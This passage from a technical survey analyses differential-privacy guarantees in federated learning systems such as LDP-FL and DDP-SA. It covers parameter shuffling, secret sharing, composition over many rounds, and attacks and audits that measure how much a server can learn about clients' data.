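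Sun and colleagues conclude that the server "cannot infer more information about a particular client", and that ε-LDP for each weight is therefore sufficient. By the same reasoning, they argue that the budget doesn't accumulate if the server can't connect a client's reports across rounds. In their view, shuffling whole models, as earlier systems did, would remove the factor T but leave dε.

A simple test shows that a server can combine what a client's reports reveal without linking them, so the argument's assumption that linking is necessary is false.

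Suppose the shuffling works perfectly and 100 clients take part. Since each report has only two possible values, the server sees only how many clients sent the higher value at each of the 10,000 positions. Suppose also that replacing one client's whole dataset, which a client-level guarantee allows, moves all of its weights from the top of the range to the bottom. At ε = 1, the client sends about 7,311 higher values before the replacement and about 2,689 after it.

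The server adds up all its counts. If the other 99 clients' weights are near the middle of the range, they contribute about 495,000 higher values, and this number typically varies by about 500 by chance. The definition allows the server to know those weights, so it can subtract the expected number. The difference of about 4,620 between the two cases is more than nine times the chance variation, so the server will guess wrong only a few times in a million. A guarantee of ε = 1 for the whole model would limit the server's advantage to 0.46.

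So the whole-model claim is false even with a perfect shuffle. The client's data slightly affect all 10,000 counts, and the server can add up these effects without knowing who sent which value.

Real training is unlikely to produce two models at opposite ends of every range, and the test is much weaker when the models are similar. If the weights differ by a tenth of r, the gap shrinks to about 230 and the advantage to about 0.18, compared with 0.98 when the server can link the reports. Parameter shuffling clearly helps, but how much depends on the number of clients, which doesn't appear in Sun and colleagues' argument.

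### What a shuffling theorem gives

Privacy amplification by shuffling is the rigorous version of this idea. If clients send ε-LDP messages through a shuffler that removes their names and mixes the order, the shuffled messages satisfy central differential privacy with a smaller ε. Balle, Bell, Gascón and Nissim prove this in *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019) by splitting each client's randomiser into a part that depends on its data and a part that doesn't. For the noisy bit at ε = 1, the part that doesn't depend on the data is the fair coin toss that clients send 54% of the time. Among 100 clients, about 54 reports are fair tosses, and these hide any one client's contribution.

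Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, use a similar picture, in which each of the other clients has some chance of producing a "clone" of the target's message. Up to a constant, they bound the new ε by

(1 − e^(−ε)) · √(e^ε · ln(1/δ)/n).

The protection improves with the square root of the number of clients n and weakens quickly as the local ε grows.

These theorems cover one message per client. Liu and colleagues extend the result from the *Privacy Blanket* paper to a client that sends d weights, each through its own shuffle. For reports with two possible values, the ε for one position is

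ε₁ = √(14 · ln(2/δ₁) · (e^ε + 1)/(n − 1)),

provided that this comes to no more than 1. One client's data can change every position, so the d guarantees compose. The strong composition theorem, which Girgis, Data and colleagues (2020), in *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning*, also use for repeated rounds, gives a total of

ε₁ · √(2d · ln(1/δ₁)) + d · ε₁ · (e^(ε₁) − 1).

The overall δ is (d + 1)·δ₁. The table gives the totals for 10,000 weights, one round, a local ε of 1 and an overall δ of 10^(−5).

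| Clients | Total ε from the theorem | Total ε from a normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No result | About 104 |
| 500 | No result | About 33 |
| 10,000 | 1,540 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 33 | 0.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 2.3 | 0.05 |

The theorem gives no result below about 1,116 clients, because ε₁ would exceed 1. Its constants are also loose. The last column gives an unproven estimate that is probably much closer to the true leakage than the theorem's bound. The estimate models the random variation in each count as Gaussian noise with the smallest variance the randomiser allows, which gives ρ = 0.54·d/n, and converts ρ to ε with the formula used for Distributed HDMM.

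Newer methods of calculating the bound should narrow the gap between the columns. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2023) tightens the result and extends it to clients that send several messages, and *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) develops another way to compute it. These methods can't bring the total down to 1 for 100 clients, because the counting test works whichever theorem an analyst uses.

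With 100 clients and ε = 1, as in the MNIST experiment, parameter shuffling would thus reduce the total ε for a 10,000-weight model from 10,000 to roughly 100 per round, which is still a very weak guarantee. For CIFAR-10, with 500 clients and ε = 10, shuffling gives practically no amplification even for one weight. At that ε, a client sends a fair coin toss about once in 11,000 reports, so the 500 reports for a given weight will usually include no coin tosses.

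### Conditions on the channel and the clients

The figures in the table also assume that nobody can link a client's reports to one another. Each client sends 10,000 separate messages per round, and if it sends them over a single connection, the server can group them even if their timing is random. Liu and colleagues use a separate shuffler and state that their system falls back to ordinary LDP if the shuffler colludes with the server. The equivalent failure in LDP-FL would bring the privacy loss back to the full dε.

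The contents of the messages can also identify a client. *Fingerprint Attack* (2023) describes how a server can de-anonymise clients whose whole gradients pass through a shuffler. LDP-FL gives the server less identifying information, because reports for the same position take only two values if every client uses the same c and r. Sun and colleagues say that clients may choose their own, and that LDP still holds because each weight gets its own noise. But if one client uses r = 0.08 while the rest use 0.075, its reports at ε = 1 are ±0.173 instead of ±0.162, and the server can identify all of them as coming from the same client. If a client's data determine its choice of range, even the single-weight guarantee fails, because some reports are possible under one dataset and impossible under another. The algorithm avoids this problem because the server sends every client the same ranges.

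Finally, amplification depends on the number of honest clients in the round, as the shared noise in Distributed HDMM did. If 99 of the 100 clients show the server what they sent, the server can identify the last client's entire randomised model by elimination.

### Criticism and later systems

In a footnote, Fu and colleagues object to the claim because parameter shuffling doesn't match the definition of the shuffle model, avoids splitting the privacy budget only by assuming that parameters in different layers are independent, and doesn't amplify privacy. The independence assumption leads to parallel composition, the rule that when separate mechanisms run on separate people's data, the total ε is the largest individual ε instead of the sum. The rule doesn't apply here because a client computes every weight from the same dataset.

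They are right that Sun and colleagues did not prove any amplification, though the table suggests that a perfect shuffle with enough clients would provide some. They also list two later systems that adopted parameter shuffling.

Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026), in *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested shuffling against source inference attacks, in which the server knows that a record was in the training data and tries to work out which client holds it. The clients sent exact parameters without noise. The server had a dataset similar to the target client's real training data and 5% of its size.

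To undo the shuffling, the server starts from the average model and goes through the parameters of the last layer one at a time. For each parameter, it tries each client's value and keeps the one that makes the model most accurate on the small dataset. It then uses the rebuilt model for source inference. With 10 clients holding very different parts of CIFAR-10, the attack was right 50% of the time without shuffling and 28% of the time with parameter-level shuffling, compared with 10% for random guessing.

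This is only indirect evidence about LDP-FL, whose two-valued reports leave the server far fewer choices at each position. Athanasiou and colleagues propose a remedy that gives each position a similar form. Each client encodes its parameters as strings of bits, and the shuffler mixes the bits from all clients, so the server can only count the 1s and recover each parameter's sum. Source inference then does no better than guessing. LDP-FL's perfectly shuffled reports also reveal only a sum per position, but the counting test used only those sums. As with secure aggregation, a client-level ε still requires noise in the sums.

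*IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) comes closest to defending parameter shuffling. Each client limits the length of its whole update and adds Gaussian noise to it. A trusted shuffler then groups clients with similar ε and shuffles their values separately at each position. The theorem states only that shuffling preserves each client's local guarantee, which follows from post-processing. The evidence for an additional benefit comes from experiments. An attacker trying to infer broad features of a client's data, such as whether a household used electricity mainly by day or by night, was right 78% of the time without shuffling, 69% with whole updates shuffled, and 33% with individual parameters shuffled.

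They also argue that recombination is infeasible because four clients and 10,000 parameters allow about 10^6021 possible combinations. This is weak support for privacy, because the attack by Athanasiou and colleagues chooses one parameter at a time. The number of trials it needs is only the number of clients times the number of parameters in the last layer. The attack does need data similar to the target's, as Riya and colleagues point out, and noise would make it harder. The number of combinations also doesn't affect the counting test, which doesn't recombine anything.

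Riya and colleagues add noise to the whole update, so their ε covers all the parameters together and doesn't have to be multiplied by d, which was the problem Sun and colleagues faced. Girgis and colleagues had already taken this approach in 2020 by treating the entire gradient as one input to the randomiser. High dimension still reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues give the error of an average under LDP as on the order of √(d·log d)/(ε√n), so a model with 100 times as many parameters needs more than 100 times as many clients for the same error.

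Other systems reduce the number of parameters each client reports. Liu and colleagues had 1,000 clients train the 7,850-weight model with a local budget of 78.5. The central ε for one pass fell from 0.91 when clients reported every weight to 0.24 when they reported a small random selection, because the server didn't know whose weights were in the sample. A third version, in which each client reported its largest changes, was 55.5% more accurate than random selection, and Liu and colleagues give its ε as 0.24 too. That figure is doubtful, because the sampling theorem requires a random choice, but here the client's data determine which weights it reports. Without the benefit from sampling, Liu and colleagues calculate an ε of 20.53.

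In *Multi-Message Shuffled Privacy in Federated Learning* (Girgis and Diggavi, 2023), clients also sample entries of the gradient at random. They write each sampled entry in binary, give more of the privacy budget to the leading bits, which matter most for accuracy, and send bits of different significance through separate shufflers. The privacy analysis counts all of these messages towards the client's total privacy loss, which LDP-FL's analysis does not do.

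## DDP-SA: local noise combined with secret sharing over many rounds

LDP-FL needs an anonymous channel because its server receives every client's randomised weights. *DDP-SA* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) keeps the local noise but splits each noisy gradient among several servers, so no single server can read it. Clients send a new gradient every round for more than a thousand rounds, and the total ε over all rounds is the hardest part of the guarantee to defend.

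### From a gradient to shares

The system has n clients, m intermediate servers and one parameter server, which holds the model. Each round has six steps:

1. The parameter server broadcasts the model, and each client computes a separate gradient for each of its records.
2. The client clips these gradients. If the absolute values of a gradient's entries add up to more than a threshold Δ, the client scales the gradient down until they add up to Δ.
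3. The client sums the clipped gradients, adds an independent Laplace draw with λ = Δ/ε to each entry, and divides by its number of records.
4. It multiplies the result by 10^10 and rounds to whole numbers. This fixed-point encoding keeps ten decimal places.
5. It splits each whole number into m shares and sends one to each intermediate server.
6. Each intermediate server adds up the shares it has received and forwards the total. The parameter server adds the m totals, undoes the encoding and updates the model.

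Step 5 uses additive secret sharing. The client picks m − 1 shares at random and chooses the last one so that all m add up to the number it is hiding. In the real system, arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, but this example uses 100 and three servers. Alice's encoded gradient is 42 and Bob's is 15.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's shares | 17 | 88 | 37 | 42 |
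| Bob's shares | 64 | 9 | 42 | 15 |
| Forwarded total | 81 | 97 | 79 | 57 |

Suppose servers 1 and 2 pool their shares of Alice's number, 17 and 88. If her number is 42, the missing share is 37. If her number is 43, the missing share is 38, and so on through all 100 possibilities. Whatever her number, these two servers had the same 1-in-10,000 chance of receiving this pair, so the pair reveals nothing about it. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the shares don't come from a short key that an attacker could search for.

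The parameter server sees 81, 97 and 79. A simulator that knows only the sum, 57, can imitate them just as it imitated the three masked numbers earlier.

Secret sharing adds little to a client's running time. With three intermediate servers, a client took about half a millisecond per round to split its gradient and 46 milliseconds to send the shares, compared with 548 milliseconds for clipping. The main practical drawback is that the parameter server needs all m totals, so the round stops if one intermediate server fails.

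### Two layers of protection

Secret sharing hides a client's noisy gradient from any group of fewer than m intermediate servers, whatever the value of ε. If all m servers pool their shares, they recover every client's noisy gradient, and only the noise limits what they can learn from it.

Wei and colleagues calculate that if an attacker compromises each of m servers independently with probability q, it compromises all of them with probability q^m. For q = 10% and three servers, that is one in a thousand. But the servers may not be compromised independently, for example if one company runs all three or rents them from the same cloud provider.

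An eavesdropper could also collect the shares on their way to the servers, because the design relies on secret sharing instead of encrypted connections to keep messages confidential. All of a client's shares leave the same device, so its internet provider could read them and add them up to recover the message. The threat model assumes that no eavesdropper sees all the links at once, but encrypting the connections would be safer than relying on that assumption.

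As with masked sums, secret sharing doesn't protect a client if all the others collude. In the experiments with only two clients, each client could therefore work out the other's noisy gradient.

The theorem in *DDP-SA* gives the combined system the same ε as local noise alone. Its proof uses post-processing, which applies because the sum is computed from the noisy gradients without going back to the raw data. The ε couldn't be smaller without an extra assumption, because if all the servers collude, they see exactly what the server would see under ordinary LDP. The "stronger practical protection" that Wei and colleagues claim is that an attacker who compromises only some of the servers or links learns nothing about individual updates, and that the parameter server sees only sums.

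To quantify the second benefit, suppose six clients with equally large datasets take part at ε = 0.1, and one record moves a single parameter's gradient by the full Δ. If an attacker sees the noisy gradient from the client holding that record, its best test for whether the record is present has an advantage of about 0.05. If it sees only the sum, the noise from the other five clients also hides the record, and the advantage falls to about 0.012. This extra protection disappears if the other clients reveal their noise, but the guarantee at ε = 0.1 remains.

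*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) presents Clover, a system in which clients split their updates into shares for three servers without adding local noise, and the servers jointly add noise to the total. Its accuracy is comparable to that of training with a trusted server. But if the servers pooled all their shares, they would recover each client's exact update, whereas in DDP-SA they would recover only the update with its full local noise.

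### An accuracy gain that sharing can't explain

Wei and colleagues tested the system on a small artificial problem, in which a model with three parameters learns the rule y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from 6,000 training examples. At ε = 0.1, the model explained 96.7% of the variation in the test labels with DDP-SA and 93.6% with local noise alone. DDP-SA also did better at the other values of ε they tried, up to 0.6, and for every number of clients from two to six. They conclude that it can reach a given accuracy with a smaller ε than local noise alone.

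This conclusion doesn't follow, because the secret sharing can't have caused the difference. Both methods used the same clipping, noise and optimiser, so the server averages equally noisy gradients in both cases, apart from rounding errors of at most 5 × 10^(−11) per entry. In the runs without noise, accuracy was 99.99% with or without sharing, which confirms that sharing doesn't affect it.

The gap must come from chance or from some other difference between the two implementations. A difference in implementation seems more likely, since DDP-SA was ahead in every setting. To get better accuracy from secure aggregation at the same ε, each client would have to add less noise and rely on the other clients' noise as well, as in Distributed HDMM.

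### One record or a whole client

The post-processing step in the proof is sound, but the premise that each client's noisy gradient satisfies LDP is weak. Wei and colleagues take this premise to be true by construction. They describe the result as differential privacy "at the client level", but their algorithm scales the noise to a single record.

Clipping limits each record's gradient to Δ, so adding or removing one record changes the client's sum by at most Δ. Laplace noise with λ = Δ/ε therefore gives each record ε-differential privacy. This guarantee covers all the parameters together, so ε is not multiplied by the number of parameters, as it is in LDP-FL. But replacing a client's whole dataset of N records can change the sum by as much as 2NΔ, so the guarantee weakens to 2Nε at the client level.

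In the experiment with six clients, each client held 1,000 training records, so at ε = 0.1 the client-level ε is 200 for a single round. After the client divides by 1,000, its noise has a λ of Δ/100. Suppose a server that sees the noisy gradient must distinguish two datasets whose average gradients differ by Δ/5 in one parameter. That gap is 20 times λ, so a cut-off halfway between the two values gives the wrong answer about twice in 100,000 tries.

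A client-level ε of 0.1 would require noise 2,000 times as wide, and the experiments don't test whether training would still work with that much noise. Wei and colleagues may use "client level" to mean only that clients add the noise themselves, which isn't the usual meaning.

The record-level guarantee also depends on the number of records and the clipping threshold, neither of which the noise protects. The parameter server's update formula uses each client's number of records. If two datasets differ by one added record, this number is enough to tell them apart. The usual solution is to treat the number as public and compare datasets that differ by one replaced record. But replacing a record can change the sum by 2Δ, so the noise used for ε = 0.1 then gives ε = 0.2.

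(The formula has a separate problem when clients hold different numbers of records. It applies a client's weight to the combined sum, from which the server can no longer separate the clients' contributions. Each client would have to apply its own weight before splitting its gradient.)

Wei and colleagues set the threshold Δ to the median size of the unclipped gradients across training. That median depends on the private data, and a single record can shift it, so using its exact value causes privacy loss that isn't included in ε. A designer could avoid this by fixing Δ in advance, or by estimating the median with a differentially private method and counting that method's privacy loss toward the budget.

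### Counts, participation and timing

Even with perfect noise and sharing, the servers can see which clients sent shares in each round, and the parameter server needs the clients' record counts. Either could be sensitive. If hospitals are training a model on a rare disease, for example, a hospital's count may reveal how many patients it has treated.

Even if the update formula hid the record count, a slow reply would still suggest a large dataset, because a client clips its records one at a time and clipping accounts for 92% of its measured time per round. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) lists timing among the side channels through which an implementation can leak data even when its privacy proof is correct.

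A simulation proof can treat these details as permitted leakage, as Starlit's theorem does with the number of entries from each bank. Clients would need other measures to hide them, such as replying at fixed times and using the same number of records.

### Noise with a limited number of digits

The privacy proof also assumes that the Laplace noise can be any real number, but computers draw it from a finite set. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) gives an example where this breaks the guarantee. A program picks one of 2,048 evenly spaced numbers, turns it into Laplace noise with a logarithm and adds the result to the input, all in 16-bit arithmetic. In theory it satisfies ε = 1 for the inputs 0 and 1. The paper's verification tool found outputs that one of these inputs can produce and the other can't. The likelihood ratio for such an output is infinite, so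 the program doesn't satisfy the definition for any ε.

Higher precision doesn't solve the problem. In 2012, Ilya Mironov demonstrated an attack based on such gaps in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

The DDP-SA experiments used PyTorch, which works with 32-bit numbers by default. Between 1 and 2, these numbers are about 1.2 × 10^(−7) apart, or more than 1,000 steps on the grid created by rounding to ten decimal places. At this precision, the rounding is too fine to help hide the gaps. With 64-bit numbers, it would merge many neighbouring outputs and reduce the problem, but the proof would still need to account for what remains.

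Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, identify a related flaw in six published protocols that generate noise inside a secure computation. Most of these draw standard noise on a fixed-point grid and multiply it by a public number s. If s is 3, the noise is always a multiple of three grid steps. An attacker who knows the true answer is either 5 or 6 steps, and sees a noisy answer of 11, can conclude it was 5. A smaller nominal ε requires wider noise, which leaves larger gaps and makes the attack easier.

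Fu and Wang tested the attack on the sampler described for DP-BREM+, a federated learning system whose noisy output in each round has 26,010 entries. The attacker had to decide which of two datasets, differing in one record, had produced the output, and was right every time when s was at least 2.

This attack doesn't apply directly to DDP-SA, where clients add the noise before converting to the grid and the server normally sees a sum containing several clients' noise. DDP-SA could still use Fu and Wang's remedy, which is to draw whole-number noise from a discrete version of the distribution so that every grid point is possible. Its clients already convert their gradients to whole numbers, so they could do that first and then add whole-number noise, with a small allowance for the effect of rounding on Δ.

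### A thousand rounds

The ε in these calculations covers a single round, but DDP-SA's clients send a new noisy gradient every round. Wei and colleagues work through an example with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds. Basic composition, which adds up the ε's, gives a total of 100. Advanced composition, another name for the strong composition theorem applied earlier to LDP-FL's weights, gives 24.09 with a failure probability of 10^(−4).

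A total of 24 still permits a likelihood ratio of about 29 billion. An attacker who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that a particular record was in the data could end up with odds of 29,000 to 1 that it was. Advanced composition gives a much smaller total than basic composition, but neither rules out near-certain identification.

The actual leakage is smaller than this. If a record moves the same parameter's gradient by the full Δ in all 1,000 rounds, then by a normal approximation, an attacker who sees all of the client's noisy gradients can detect the record with an advantage of about 0.88, up from 0.05 in a single round. An attacker who sees only the sums from six equally large clients has an advantage of about 0.36. Secret sharing therefore reduces the leakage considerably over a long training run, provided the other clients keep their noise secret.

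Wei and colleagues report 2,436 communication rounds for DDP-SA in one place and 1,218 in another. The total time of 203 minutes, at 10 seconds per round, fits the lower figure, so the higher one probably counts uploads and downloads separately. For 1,218 rounds at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is about 122 under basic composition and 28 under advanced composition. If neighbouring datasets differ by a replaced record, making ε = 0.2 per round, the total is 84 even under advanced composition.

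To keep the total ε at 1 across 1,000 rounds, advanced composition allows an ε of about 0.007 per round, so the noise must be about 14 times as wide as in the experiments. Wei and colleagues suggest that designers could use more of the privacy budget in early rounds, when gradients tend to be larger. Later rounds would then need wider noise to keep the same total.

In *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage*, Behnia, Birrell and colleagues (2025) track each client's privacy loss separately, counting only the updates that client sends. By advanced composition, a client that joins 100 of the 1,000 rounds has a total privacy loss of about 5.3, compared with 24 for a client that joins all of them. The paper uses Gaussian noise and a different formula, but the principle is the same.

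Their bound holds even if the server is dishonest about the models it sends out. The server can base each new request only on updates the client has already sent, and the client adds fresh noise to each answer. The guarantee covers one record, as DDP-SA's does.

### Does the leakage level off?

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* that the total doesn't have to keep growing. (The lead author is not the Sun of LDP-FL.) They conclude that the worst-case leakage approaches a fixed limit as the number of rounds increases when each client takes several training steps with clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the model it sends back, and the server averages the results.

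Their analysis concerns an attacker who sees only the final model. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) contrasts this assumption with the standard one, in which the attacker also sees the intermediate models. If the intermediate models stay hidden, noise from later rounds can help mask information from earlier rounds. In each round of DDP-SA, however, the parameter server sees the sum and every client receives the new model.

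So the result doesn't cover a server that sees each client's updates. Sun, Zhang and colleagues call protecting the privacy of uploads "straightforward" and leave it out of their analysis. Their bound also relies on the averaged noise of all the clients, but an individual upload contains only that client's noise. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) obtains a similar limit for the final model by assuming that the parameters stay within a bounded range. For a server that observes each round's updates, the privacy loss in its analysis still accumulates.

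Even for the final model, the claim is too strong if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stays constant. The theorem requires only that the loss be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the model changes. A loss whose gradient doesn't change with the model meets this condition. If a client has a single record that pushes the model either up or down, each round under such a loss moves the two possible average models apart by the same distance. After T rounds, they are T times as far apart as after one, but the accumulated noise is only √T times as wide. The gap relative to the noise therefore grows with √T, and after 1,000 rounds it is about 32 times what it was after one.

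The formula in the theorem contradicts this. If the smoothness and learning rate are such that differences between models can grow by 10% per round, the formula limits the leakage to 4.6 times that of one round. The mistake seems to be in a set of weights that the proof requires to be between 0 and 1. Minimising the bound without that restriction reproduces the published formula, but makes the first weight about 1.9 in this example. With the restriction, the method gives only the ordinary composition bound.

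An earlier paper, *It's Our Loss* (2024), describes a known result for linear losses that implies the same √T growth when a record is used in every round. It also constructs a loss for which the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together.

The argument by Sun, Zhang and colleagues is better supported when the learning rate in round t is proportional to 1/t. The updates then shrink while the noise stays the same, so each round reveals less than the one before. They limit the leakage over T rounds to √(2 − 1/T) times that of the first round, which is always less than 1.42 times. Ordinary composition gives a lower limit of 1.28 times, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64 and the limit is its square root. It also doesn't require the intermediate models to be hidden. Leakage to a server that sees a client's individual uploads is greater, ten times as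 much with 100 clients, but it is also limited.

DDP-SA wouldn't benefit from a shrinking learning rate. Its clients add noise to the gradient, and the server applies the learning rate afterwards, which shrinks the gradient and the noise together. To get a similar effect, the clients would have to reduce ε, for example to 0.1/t in round t. By basic composition, the total ε over 1,000 rounds would be only 0.75, but the noise in the last round would be 1,000 times as wide as in the first.

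## What servers have extracted in attacks and privacy tests

The totals calculated for LDP-FL and DDP-SA are upper limits on what a server could learn. Researchers find lower limits by attacking a system and measuring how often they succeed. The best-known attacks on secure aggregation and on LDP are consistent with the proven guarantees but contradict broader claims people make about them, such as that a sum hides each client's update.

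*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) reports attacks by a server that received clients' updates without noise or masks. In its tests on small colour photographs, a server that only watched the updates could tell whether a given photograph was in a client's training data 79.2% of the time. A server that also tampered with the training was right 82.1% of the time, or 87.3% if it isolated the client from the others.

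Masks stop an attacker from using individual messages to identify training records. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), up to 70% of the records an attacker flagged as training data were flagged correctly when it saw unmasked updates, compared with about 50%, no better than chance, when it saw masked ones. This is consistent with the simulation proof, since a masked message on its own is a random number. The attacks that work against secure aggregation use the sum of the updates.

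### Sending clients different models

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, by Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, describes how a malicious server can obtain one client's exact gradient from the sum of all clients' gradients. The server sends the normal model to its target and a rigged model to every other client. The rigged model produces a zero gradient on any data, so the sum equals the target's gradient.

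A server can rig a model through its ReLUs, common components that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If the server gives every ReLU in a layer a large negative offset, the layer outputs zero for any realistic input. Small changes to the parameters of that layer or the layers before it then have no effect on the model's error, so their gradients are zero.

In the earlier example, clients A, B and C held 4, 9 and 2, and the server learned only the sum, 15. If the server rigs the models of B and C, they both submit 0. With the same masks as before, the server receives 22, 78 and 4. These add up to A's number, 4, when the arithmetic wraps around at 100.

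The simulation proof still holds under this attack. It covers every possible list of inputs, including (4, 0, 0), and the simulator still needs only the sum, which is now 4. The attack would work equally well if a trusted party did the adding. It also works against aggregation protocols proven secure against malicious servers, because those proofs also take the honest clients' inputs as given. The server influences those inputs before aggregation starts and can then follow every step of the protocol.

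Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous version. The server alters a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions, in the model it sends to the target, so that their gradients are non-zero only if the target's data have a certain property, such as containing a particular record. The other clients' models produce zero gradients for those parameters and otherwise train normally. The server can therefore check those entries in the sum to learn whether the target's data have the property.

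Neither version depends on the number of clients, since a thousand clients who submit zeros hide the target no better than two do. Clients could detect that the server sent them different models by comparing short fingerprints of what they received, provided the server can't tamper with the comparison. The server could still send everyone the same altered model and learn whether anyone in the group has the record, but not who.

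If the clients had added noise as in Distributed HDMM, the server would receive A's gradient plus all the clients' noise. The ε for a noisy sum holds for any values the other clients might submit, including zeros, so model inconsistency doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Other clients' updates as a source of noise

A server that sends every client the same model still learns the exact sum of their updates. Many papers assume this is harmless because the other clients' updates hide any single one. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests this assumption by treating the other updates as local noise.

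Write x for the target's update and y for the sum of the n other updates, so that the server sees x + y. With many independent clients, y is approximately Gaussian. Suppose the server has narrowed the target's update down to two candidates, x and x′. How well it can choose between them depends on

Δ² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′),

where Σ describes how much the entries of y vary and how they vary together. Δ is the distance between the candidates measured in units of the noise. If the server balances its two kinds of error, each has a probability of Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. That is 31% for Δ = 1 and 0.6% for Δ = 5.

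For a model with d parameters, Ngo and colleagues show that the most distinguishable pair of bounded updates has

Δ ≥ 2√(d/n).

The candidates can differ in each parameter, so evidence accumulates across parameters as it did across the vector of noisy features. A model with 7,850 parameters would need at least 31,400 other clients to reduce Δ to 1. Splitting the model into pieces and aggregating them separately doesn't help, because the leaks from the pieces add up.

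They then ran the attack on a 210-parameter model trained on the ADULT dataset and a 7,850-parameter model trained on handwritten digits. Each round used 60 to 90 of 100 clients. The server simulated 25,000 client updates to estimate the noise, searched simulated updates for the pair easiest to tell apart, and guessed which of the two the target had sent. On ADULT, after a single round, it could keep its error rate at about 0.5% whichever update the target had sent. Going from 60 clients to 90 made little difference. The attack was more accurate on the larger model.

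Revealing only the sum of clients' updates gives each update very little local differential privacy. This doesn't contradict the security proof for secure aggregation, which shows only that the server learns nothing beyond the sum.

These tests also don't show that the server can detect a single record, despite the paper's title. The server knows two very different updates and only has to decide which one the client sent. Each client in the ADULT experiment held about 300 records, and replacing one of them would normally change the update much less. The test is fair for LDP, which has to cover the worst pair of inputs, but it is weak evidence about a typical record.

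A server can also compare sums from different rounds. If the numbers from A, B and C add up to 15 in one round, and those from B and C add up to 11 in the next, A's number was 4, provided B's and C's haven't changed. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this type, in which the server keeps sending the same model so that the updates stay the same, and uses its knowledge of who took part in each round. It fails in large deployments where a phone usually takes part only once. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) improves on the idea by recovering only a few combinations of an update's entries, which made membership inference more accurate than trying to recover the whole update.

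### How to measure ε

Researchers compare such results with a nominal ε by converting the attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε. A tester picks two inputs, x and x′, runs the randomiser on one of them, and has an attacker guess which it was. Let FP be the share of trials with x in which the attacker guesses x′, and FN the share of trials with x′ in which it guesses x.

Applying the LDP inequality to each of the two guesses, as in the derivation of the advantage bound, gives 1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP and 1 − FP ≤ e^ε · FN. Any ε for which the guarantee holds must therefore satisfy

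ε ≥ max( ln((1 − FN)/FP), ln((1 − FP)/FN) ).

If FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.2, the first term is ln 8, or 2.08, and the second is ln 4.5, or 1.50. No randomiser with ε = 1 could produce those error rates in the long run. For an (ε, δ) guarantee, the tester subtracts δ from each numerator.

In practice, the tester can only estimate the attacker's error rates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) replaces each estimate with its upper confidence limit. With 100 trials for each input and 95% limits, the bound in this example falls from 2.08 to about 1.5. If the bound is still above the ε that a designer claims, the tester has evidence that the mechanism violates its guarantee (*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, 2026).

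The number of trials also limits how large a leak the test can reveal. With the 5,000 trials and confidence limits that Ngo and colleagues used, even an attacker who never made a mistake would establish an ε of only about 7.2. Their results came close to that ceiling, so the true ε could be much higher. At ε = 7, the sum would satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee only with a δ above 0.1, which is far too large to be useful.

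A low measurement is harder to interpret because it may mean either that the mechanism leaks less than its nominal ε or that the attacker used a poor test. *KV-Auditor* (2025), which tests LDP protocols for collecting key-value pairs, reports a set of lower bounds below 0.01 for a nominal ε of 0.1. These bounds don't justify advertising ε = 0.01.

### From honest parties to collusion at ε = 4

How much does the measured ε depend on who is attacking? In *Measuring Lower Bounds of Local Differential Privacy via Adversary Instantiations*, Matsumoto, Liew and colleagues ran the same randomiser against six adversaries. The randomiser works on a whole gradient at once:

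1. The client shortens the gradient to a maximum length L if necessary.
2. It replaces the result with a vector of length exactly L, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. The shorter the gradient, the closer this choice is to a coin toss.
3. It sends a random direction, which lies on the same side as that vector with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and on the opposite side otherwise.

The message is a noisy bit indicating which side of a random dividing line the gradient is on. In the most realistic test, an honest client computed gradients for two ordinary images with an honest model, and the attacker knew both gradients and saw a randomised version of one of them. At a nominal ε of 4, the measured ε was 0.94. If both inputs are equally likely, an attacker limited to ε = 0.94 could identify the correct one at most 72% of the time, compared with 98% at ε = 4.

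An attacker who saw only the updated model was even less successful. In one set of tests with honest clients, the measured ε was 0.12 when one client contributed to the update and 0.06 when ten did.

Matsumoto and colleagues then let the client assist the attacker. Slightly altering an image didn't help. Using a damaged model to lengthen one of the gradients had little effect, because the randomiser shortens long gradients. But when the second gradient was the first with its sign reversed, the measured ε jumped to 3.99. Opposite gradients always lie on opposite sides of the dividing line, so the attacker can read the noisy bit directly.

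In another test, the client and server colluded. The server trained a model on images with only one label, so that an image with any other label would produce a long gradient, and the client again reversed the gradient's sign. The measured ε was 4.07. A client can get the same effect by submitting an artificial gradient of length L and its opposite. Matsumoto and colleagues prove that this attack reaches the theoretical limit.

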